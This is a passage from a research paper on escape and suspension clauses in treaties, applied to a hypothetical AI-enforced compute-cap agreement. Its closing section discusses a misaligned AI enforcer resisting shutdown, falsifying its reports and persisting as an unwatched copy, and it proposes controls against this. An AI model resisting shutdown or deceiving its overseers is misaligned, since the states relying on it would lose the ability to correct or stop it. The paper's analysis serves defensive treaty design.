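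Strict review seems most dangerous when it takes away something a state never meant to give up and that state can manage without the treaty. Both conditions applied to the United States at the WTO, while smaller economies that lost safeguard cases could not manage so easily without the WTO. An AI agreement between the two leading states would be exposed to the same danger, because each might believe it could do without the agreement.

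### An end date matters less than who can extend it

The average European derogation lasted about four years, and the Bank of England's suspension of gold payments lasted 24 years, which gives some support to the claim that open-ended clauses lead to long suspensions. But counting renewals is a poor test of that claim, because Peru's many short notices would add far more to the count than Israel's single open-ended one.

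A firm end date is not enough to end a suspension either. El Salvador repeatedly renewed its state of emergency, and the EU replaced its steel safeguard with permanent tariff changes. Stable democracies usually ended their derogations quickly even without a treaty deadline, unless violence was severe.

It matters more whether the government that benefits from a suspension can prolong it alone. The United States needed other governments' votes to renew its exemption for peacekeepers, but it can keep the Appellate Body closed on its own.

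An end date restrains a government only if extending the suspension requires the consent of someone the suspension hurts. Parliament let the Bank of England postpone its return to gold after 1815. EU ministers have approved the defence clause for 19 of the 27 members, and a minister who expects to need the same flexibility has little reason to refuse it to others.

### An outside cause makes a suspension easier to start

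Investors could tell that a war was a real reason and not an excuse, but they could not tell when a country had reached a "fundamental disequilibrium". The pandemic likewise gave EU governments an obvious reason to suspend their budget limits. These cases support the claim that people trust a trigger more when it is outside the control of the government invoking it.

Treaty rules have not always required an outside cause. The WTO panel in the Russian transit case accepted an emergency that followed Russia's own annexation of Crimea. Even when there is an outside cause, a government may use its freedom from the rules for something other than the stated purpose. Türkiye faced a real coup attempt in 2016 but used emergency powers against people who were not sufficiently connected to it. The EU extended a clause activated for defence to cover energy.

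Trust can also make a suspension last longer. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that voters and judges tend to rally behind the government when a threat comes from abroad. They find that long derogations by democracies with strong courts coincided with severe violence by foreigners or from across a border. Voters may have been right to support some of these measures, but a government that keeps their support has less reason to end the emergency. An outside threat is therefore better evidence for starting a suspension than for continuing it.

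### Expectations do harm where it pays to act early

Currency regimes provide nearly all the evidence that expecting a clause to be used can be as harmful as using it. Under the Exchange Rate Mechanism, investors who expected a devaluation helped cause one. Helfer argues that a slower version of this problem occurs in other treaties, because states that fear their partners will leave have less reason to spend money on complying. This is plausible, but Helfer does not measure the effect.

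In trade, by contrast, governments kept lowering their tariffs for decades although everyone knew that safeguards were available. Kucik and Reinhardt found that states with an antidumping mechanism accepted tighter caps on their tariffs. The expectation that the Bank of England could issue more notes ended Britain's banking panic of 1847.

The difference is probably whether anyone can gain by acting first. A currency trader can sell within minutes and profit if the government devalues, whereas a foreign government that expects its neighbour to restrict public meetings gains nothing by acting first. Rivals in an arms agreement look more like the traders, since each could prepare weapons in case the other left. But none of these regimes provides a clear example of this, so applying the claim to an AI agreement relies on an analogy with currency markets.

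### How common these clauses are

Most treaties let a state withdraw but not pause its obligations. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, finds that 70 percent of a random sample of 234 agreements contain a withdrawal clause and 19 percent contain an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or limited duration. The sample includes 103 agreements on economics, 47 on security, 43 on the environment and 41 on human rights.

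In earlier versions of the sample, escape clauses and withdrawal clauses were both more common in human-rights agreements than in security agreements. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite research by Koremenos for the finding on escape clauses. For withdrawal clauses, Helfer cites a study by Koremenos and Allison Nau of 142 agreements. Sixty percent of them had a withdrawal clause, including almost all the human-rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. Most of the 142 agreements had only two parties, and Helfer suspects that withdrawal clauses are more common in treaties with more parties.

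The sample is a poor guide to trade agreements, where Helfer notes that escape clauses are quite common. Koremenos (2009) reports in *The Continent of International Law* that the sample's economic agreements came from the UN's subject headings for monetary matters, investment, finance and agricultural commodities. General trade agreements such as GATT would mostly fall outside these headings.

Economic agreements also tend to be temporary. *(Re)discovering the continent*, a chapter in Koremenos's later book, reports that more than 80 percent of them have a fixed end date, compared with just over half of environmental agreements. A state that dislikes a short agreement can wait for it to expire, but a fixed duration probably does not replace an escape clause. Koremenos's earlier research, which Helfer summarises, found that the two seem to solve different problems.

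An AI agreement would probably count as a security agreement, and security negotiators have used escape clauses less than human-rights negotiators have. Security negotiators are more used to outside monitoring, at least in disarmament. According to the same chapter, 63 percent of disarmament agreements give an international organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with fewer than a quarter of other security agreements.

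### Limits of the evidence

Koremenos's figures describe what negotiators wrote, not what governments later did. At least two people coded each agreement independently and disagreed on about 4 percent of the questions on average, so misreadings are probably a minor problem. The sample's omission of informal agreements is more serious. The export restraints that governments used instead of safeguards were often informal, so a study of treaty texts can miss much of the flexibility that states have.

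States also choose which treaties to join, and negotiators choose which treaties get an escape clause. The conventions against genocide and torture prohibit derogations because they protect rights that no emergency can justify suspending. If governments obeyed these treaties less than the ICCPR, the reason might be their subject matter rather than the lack of an escape clause. Koremenos and colleagues similarly warn that researchers who study only cases in which states faced a certain problem and adopted a certain design may wrongly conclude that the problem always leads to that design.

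States also choose whether to invoke an escape clause, and most states in an emergency did not derogate. Some had no need to, while others broke their obligations without telling anyone. Lists of derogations omit these secret breaches, so a clause may be rarely used because states obey the treaty or because they ignore it. Helfer adds that states may avoid using a clause they are entitled to use because they worry about their reputation or lack power.

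Hafner-Burton and colleagues also assume that governments do not create emergencies in order to derogate. They found no evidence that governments do, and a statistical model that accounted for how countries enter the sample gave the same results. The assumption is reasonable for civil wars, which are destructive and dangerous to start. It would be much less safe for a fault in an AI enforcer, which a state might be able to cause easily and in secret.

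There is also little evidence on how escape clauses work when many states use them at once. Rosendorff and Milner's model has only two governments, and Koremenos and colleagues leave open whether the model's threat of punishment would remain credible in a large group.

Finally, nobody can observe the same treaty with and without its clause. The 1995 safeguard reform allows a comparison over time, but the WTO changed its courts and many other rules in the same year. Ukraine may offer the closest comparison. In one war, it suspended obligations under both the European Convention, which has an escape clause, and the landmine treaty, which has none. The other parties to the landmine treaty rejected the suspension. This suggests a clause can keep a state's emergency measures within a treaty. But letting a government detain people is very different from letting it lay mines, and the other parties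 might have objected just as strongly to a clause that allowed mines in wartime.

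## A suspension clause for an AI enforcer, worked through

Suppose twelve states agree to cap the computing power each may use to train an AI model, and an AI enforcer polices the cap. Two rivals, Arden and Borea, own most of the chips. The treaty has twelve members so that ten others can judge a dispute between the rivals. The treaty, its members and the values in the calculations are invented.

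The physical arrangements follow the proposal by Scher and colleagues. It would ban clusters with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Human inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. In this example, meters in each facility record power use and network traffic. The enforcer reads the meters, decides whether a training run has exceeded the cap, and can pause or disable the chips.

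### Why one clause is not enough

Arden might want relief because of an emergency, such as needing to train a model above the cap to defend its hospitals against a cyberattack. The enforcer is working properly, so the remedy is to lift Arden's duty for that one training run. Or Arden might suspect that the enforcer is misreading its meters. Then Arden's duty should stay in force while the enforcer's powers are suspended.

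A single clause covering both emergencies and suspected faults would cause harm in either case. If an emergency in Arden halted the enforcer, all twelve states would escape enforcement, and nothing would stop Arden from adding a second training run. If a suspected fault lifted the cap, one broken meter would allow the training runs that the treaty exists to prevent. The price of invoking the clause would also be wrong in one of the two cases, since only a state that exceeds the cap puts the others at risk.

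The draft therefore has two clauses.

| Part | Emergency in one state | Suspected fault in the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event outside the state's control that it cannot deal with under the cap | A specific error by the enforcer that the claimant did not cause |
| Who judges it | The other parties, before the training run starts | A standing technical panel, after an automatic 48-hour halt |
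| Price | An equal cut in the state's later training allowance | A deposit of training allowance, refunded if the panel confirms the fault |
| Protected core | Full enforcement against everyone, except for the one permitted run | The cap, the meters, the records and the inspectors' access |
| Time limit | The length of the permitted run | 14 days, or less if breakout time is short |
| Return to normal | The cap applies again, and the parties hold the new model jointly | The enforcer's powers return automatically |

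The emergency clause works much like a derogation or a safeguard measure, but it is much harder to reverse. A government can lift a curfew or a tariff when the emergency ends, whereas a model trained above the cap would still exist. Joint custody would help only if nobody had kept a copy, which would be hard to check. Negotiators might reasonably leave out the emergency clause, but the fault clause is harder to do without because no state can repair a shared enforcer by itself.

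### Building the fault clause

The trigger comes from the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*. In critical circumstances, Article 6 lets a government restrict imports for up to 200 days while it finishes its investigation, as long as a preliminary one has found clear evidence of serious injury. An AI agreement would need a much faster version. Under the draft, a state files a written claim that identifies the decision it disputes and the fault it suspects, and filing it suspends the enforcer's coercive powers for 48 hours. A rise in violation notices is not enough on its own. A fault that the claimant caused does not count either, a condition borrowed from the plea of necessity.

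The clause is self-judging only for those 48 hours. The powers then return unless the panel finds clear evidence of a fault. The closest precedent for such a quick decision is Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the one facing it takes part in the decision. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so the procedure is an untested model. Unlike the convention, the draft gives the decision to engineers instead of a council of governments, since the issue is whether a machine is working. To extend a suspension, the draft requires the votes of three-quarters of the parties,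 not counting the claimant or any state facing an enforcement action.

The price combines several precedents. Under Article 6 of the safeguards agreement, provisional measures should take the form of higher tariffs, which the government must promptly refund if the full investigation does not confirm the injury. The draft reverses this by making the claimant pay first and returning its deposit if the panel confirms the fault. Arms control treaties also penalise abuse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council considers whether a state that abused its right to an inspection should bear some of the cost. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, goes further. According to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation that would run it, a state that abuses this right can lose it for a time, along with the right to serve on the treaty's council.

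If the panel rejects a state's claim as abusive, the draft likewise bars that state from using the automatic halt for a year, though the state may still ask the panel to act. The draft omits the trade rules' waiting period because an honest state may need to report the same fault twice.

Like the derogation clauses, the draft protects a core from suspension, but it does so through engineering rather than promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* distinguishes fixed rules, which apply to every chip, from discretionary powers, which let an authority restrict particular users' chips. The draft suspends only the discretionary powers. The meters keep running, and each record goes to several countries so that no single state can delete it.

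While the enforcer is suspended, human inspectors take over its decisions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds on-site inspectors in seven of them. It also notes that when all the chips are in monitored facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. An inspector could therefore stop a forbidden training run without the enforcer. The inspectors would have to be on site already, because a team that had to travel might arrive too late.

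Inspectors are slower than an AI system and may see military or commercial secrets. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this conflict between transparency and security as a major obstacle to AI agreements. Borea might also abuse the clause by filing a false claim just to get its own people into Arden's data centres. Inspectors at the rivals' sites should therefore come from the other ten states.

The enforcer's powers return by default when the time limit expires, as the International Criminal Court's do after a pause. Because the enforcer may still be faulty on day 14, the draft also allows the suspension to be narrowed. Once the panel locates a fault, the enforcer immediately regains the powers that the fault does not affect. The inspectors keep only the faulty function until engineers fix it or the time runs out. Extending this narrower suspension requires a vote.

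### When a suspension is worth it

Whether a state should ask for a suspension depends on four things:

- *q* is the probability that the enforcer has the suspected fault.
- *H* is the harm that a suspension averts if the fault is real.
- *C* is the loss from lapsed enforcement if the enforcer was working properly after all.
- *k* is the price of using the clause.

A suspension averts *H* with probability *q* and causes the loss *C* with probability 1 − *q*. Without a refund, the claimant pays *k* either way. The suspension pays if *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C* + *k*, which means that

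*q* > (*C* + *k*) / (*H* + *C*)

Suppose the harm averted is 100 and the price is 2. If the suspension is short and inspectors are in place, the loss from lapsed enforcement might be 10. The threshold is then 12/110, or about 11 percent. If the suspension is long, the loss might be 60, which raises the threshold to 62/160, or about 39 percent. Weaker evidence can therefore justify a short suspension, which is a good reason to make the first halt automatic and require proof before extending it.

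The formula assumes that enforcement by a faulty enforcer is worth nothing. But an enforcer that misreads one type of chip still deters cheating on all the others. If the parties lose *C* whether or not the fault is real, the thresholds rise to 12 percent for the short suspension and 62 percent for the long one. The short suspension's threshold hardly changes, but the long suspension is now justified only if a fault is more likely than not.

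The price of a suspension must be high enough to deter false claims but low enough that an honest state will still pay it. If Borea knows there is no fault but would gain 15 from the lapse in enforcement, it will file a claim unless the price is above 15. If Arden thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a fault, and would lose 10 from lapsed enforcement if there is none, a suspension avoids an expected harm of 30 and brings an expected loss of 7, so Arden will pay up to 23. A price between 15 and 23 therefore deters Borea's false claim without deterring Arden's honest one.

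A refund widens this range. If an accurate review always returns the deposit when the fault is real, Arden expects to lose it only 70 percent of the time and will accept a price of up to 23/0.7, or about 33. Borea never gets a refund, so the lowest price that deters it is still 15.

Reviews can be wrong, however. The next table assumes that the panel is equally likely to miss a real fault and to confirm one that does not exist, whichever state files the claim.

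| How often the panel is wrong | Lowest price that deters Borea | Highest price Arden will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 | 33 |
| 20 percent of the time | 19 | 37 |
| 40 percent of the time | 25 | 43 |
| 50 percent of the time | 30 | 46 |

A less accurate panel raises both figures, because it sometimes refunds the deposit when there is no fault. The deposit must be higher to deter Borea. At 50 percent accuracy the panel is only guessing, and both figures are exactly double what they would be without a refund. The refund then no longer helps separate honest claims from false ones.

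The draft sets the deposit at 20. With an accurate review and a refund, an honest state will file a claim only if it thinks the chance of a fault is above 23 percent. A state that sees a 15 percent chance won't file, even though a suspension would be worth 6.5 before counting the deposit. The draft therefore also lets any state report a suspected fault without paying a deposit or halting anything. The panel can investigate the report, and several similar reports from different countries would be good evidence of a fault.

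The price cannot replace a time limit. If enforcement lapsed for six months, Borea's gain might be 90 instead of 15. A price above 90 would deter Borea, but Arden would never pay that much on a 30 percent suspicion.

### Breakout time as a limit on duration

Nuclear inspectors already link their deadlines to breakout time. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's principle that the time it takes to detect a diversion of nuclear material should roughly match the time a state needs to turn it into bomb components. The estimate of this conversion time assumes that the state already has the facilities, has tested the process and has built the other parts of the bomb. An AI agreement should likewise assume that the chips are installed and the forbidden training run is ready to start, rather than count on the months it takes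 to build a data centre.

The longest safe suspension is breakout time minus the time the other parties need to detect and respond to a violation. This limit covers the worst case, in which a state breaks the cap on the first day of the suspension and nobody looks for violations until the enforcer's powers return.

Breakout time also shrinks as the agreement ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while both continue to accumulate chips. The follower starts six months behind. The later it secretly resumes work, the less time it needs to catch up, because it has more chips. The table gives these catch-up times.

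| Months since the pause began | Follower with less computing power | Follower with equal computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.2 months |

Suppose the parties need ten days to detect a violation and another ten to respond. Two years into the pause, a follower with less computing power would need about 174 days to catch up, so a suspension could last about 154. A follower with equal computing power would need only 37 days, leaving 17 for a suspension. The draft's 14-day limit would just fit, with no room for a second full suspension straight after the first.

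These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months, and are not estimates of any real country's position. In the model, catching up also counts as decisive. But in Gan's main example, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the race once the leader resumes, so the true limit could be longer. It could also be much shorter if the rivals are equally capable, because a secret advance then puts the cheat ahead at once. In that case, breakout time depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a lead of six months' progress is enough, the rivals have 1.7 months to react two years into the pause.

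Better algorithms would shorten breakout time further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that dangerous training runs will need less and less computing power. A fixed number of days that was safe when the parties signed might be too long two years later, so the treaty should set the time limit by a formula and have the panel recalculate it, say, twice a year.

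A suspension clause that slows the parties' response to cheating weakens the agreement even if nobody abuses the clause. In Gan's main example, the agreement remains worth its monitoring costs for 18.9 months if the parties can respond to a violation immediately. A one-month delay in responding cuts this to 14.8 months, and a two-month delay cuts it to 10.9 months. This is a strong argument for letting inspectors act during a suspension instead of making everyone wait for the enforcer.

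In the same example, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time to make cheating unattractive. This is encouraging if human inspectors have to take over from the AI, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

Inspectors are also least useful against chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the hardest part of enforcement. They report that the research group Epoch AI could name the owner of only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and that satellites may miss facilities with fewer than about 10,000 H100s. The IAEA accepts longer detection times in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. An AI agreement could similarly allow longer suspensions once inspectors were confident they had found nearly all the chips, but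 these figures suggest that reaching that point would take a long time.

### A real fault

Arden installs a new type of chip. The enforcer misreads the chip's network traffic, mistakes ordinary use of a finished model for a training run above the cap, and pauses three data centres. Arden's officials are not certain that the enforcer is wrong, because one of their own laboratories might be running something without permission. They put the chance of a fault at 30 percent. With a refundable deposit of 20, they expect a claim to be worth 30 − 7 − 14 = 9, so they file it.

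The enforcer's coercive powers stop in all twelve countries. The three data centres restart while inspectors watch, ready to cut the power. The panel runs a known task on the new chip and compares the meter's reading with the correct figure. The reading is wrong, and the panel finds the same error at a site in another country. On the second day it rules that there is clear evidence of a fault.

By day 6 the panel has confirmed the cause. Arden gets its deposit back, and the enforcer regains its powers over every other type of chip. The engineers need until day 20 to repair the software, so on day 14 the parties vote on an extension for the new chip alone. Borea votes against it because the fault hurts its rival, but it cannot block the extension by itself. The extension goes past the 17 days calculated above, which is acceptable only because it covers few chips and a state would need longer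 to break out with them.

The repaired software then runs alongside the inspectors for several days without power to act. The enforcer takes over again when its decisions match theirs. Arden has lost some working time, but its chips never stayed off for long and the cap stayed in force throughout.

### A false claim

Borea has split a forbidden training run among several monitored sites, and the enforcer has begun to connect them. Borea claims that its meters are faulty. It expects to gain 15 if the enforcer's powers stay off for the full 14 days.

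The powers stop, but the meters keep recording and the inspectors stay in place. The panel tests the meters and finds nothing wrong. The powers return after 48 hours, so Borea has gained two days at most. It loses its deposit of 20 and its right to an automatic halt, and everyone now knows from its claim which sites to examine.

A more careful government would tamper with some of the meters before filing the claim, so that the panel would find a real error. If the panel traces the tampering to Borea, the claim fails because Borea caused the fault. If the panel misses the tampering one time in five, Borea expects to lose 16 of its 20, barely more than it hopes to gain. If the panel misses it more than one time in four, the deposit no longer deters the claim. The draft is only moderately secure against a state that supplies the enforcer's data. Raising the deposit to 25 would help but make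 honest states more reluctant to file claims.

### Where the clause could fail

If an enforcer can disable chips within seconds, a fault may do its damage before a government can write a claim under the clause. The best answer is to limit what the enforcer can do at that speed. Under Article 6 of the safeguards agreement, tariffs are the preferred provisional measure because a government can refund them. By the same reasoning, the enforcer could pause chips immediately but would need an inspector's approval to disable them permanently. This keeps most of the benefit of speed, since a paused training run makes no progress.

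A pause can still do lasting harm if the chips run a hospital or a power grid. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that chips could permanently allow approved work, such as running models already confirmed to be safe. That would protect essential services from a faulty enforcer, though a state might try to disguise a forbidden training run as approved work.

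A harder problem is that the panel may be unable to tell whether the enforcer is faulty, especially when the dispute is over a judgment such as whether two training runs are really one. If the panel does little better than guess, a higher deposit could still deter false claims, but a faulty enforcer would often get its powers back and a sound one would often stay suspended. No wording in the clause can solve this, but the parties could restrict the enforcer's coercive powers to violations that a panel can check and leave disputed judgments to a human tribunal. This would make the enforcer less useful, because a clever cheat would look for cases that the enforcer could not decide alone.

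Powerful states may also disregard the deposit. Finke recalls that Russia announced it was suspending its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and accused the United States of non-compliance. The treaty has since expired. The draft takes the deposit from a state's training allowance because a rich state would hardly notice a fine. But the other parties can collect the deposit only if they can still enforce the cap against that state.

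The chips might provide some leverage. Under one version of the hardware proposal, each chip would need an operating licence signed by any one of several major states, so all of them would have to agree to disable a chip. This would protect Arden from a hostile majority, but it would also let Borea keep licensing its own chips after refusing to pay. Requiring more signatures would make the price easier to collect but would expose every state to its rivals, which neither Arden nor Borea is likely to accept.

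The consequences that the clause attaches to suspension deter only a state that wants the agreement to continue. In the same proposal's simple model, both rivals may stay in an agreement if they see even a 10 percent chance that a race would end in catastrophe, provided they do not value winning too highly. A state that cares less about the danger, or is confident of winning, could suspend its participation regardless of the clause. The clause would still make it harder for that state to pass off its departure as a technical complaint.

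The most serious objection is that a misaligned enforcer might refuse to stop. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that some AI agents may be able to resist shutdown, and that terminating agents in high-stakes settings may be costly. It also argues that penalties are a poor way to control AI agents, because they do not necessarily share human interests. A deposit would therefore not restrain such an enforcer. Giving it human interests could backfire, since an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

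The parties would therefore need a way to stop the enforcer without its cooperation. Its authority to give orders to chips could depend on a digital key that expires every few days unless most of the parties renew it. Inspectors could also cut the power to the machines it runs on. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a complete shutdown to remain reliable when other controls leave doubt, but they are considering facilities full of declared chips. Shutting those down would not stop a copy of the enforcer on machines that nobody was watching.

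Misalignment also undermines the plan to stop the coercive powers first and leave the monitoring running, because an enforcer pursuing its own aims might falsify its reports. Inspectors would have to ignore its analysis and work from the original meter readings, which the enforcer should never be able to alter.

A complete shutdown would do more harm than an ordinary suspension, but a misaligned enforcer could do far more than either. If the loss from lapsed enforcement is 60 and the harm averted by stopping a misaligned enforcer is 1,000, a shutdown is worthwhile when the chance of misalignment is above about 6 percent. Almost any odd behaviour might justify that much suspicion, so a dishonest state could very easily demand a complete shutdown. The draft therefore requires the panel to approve one, even though a misaligned enforcer could use the delay to prepare.
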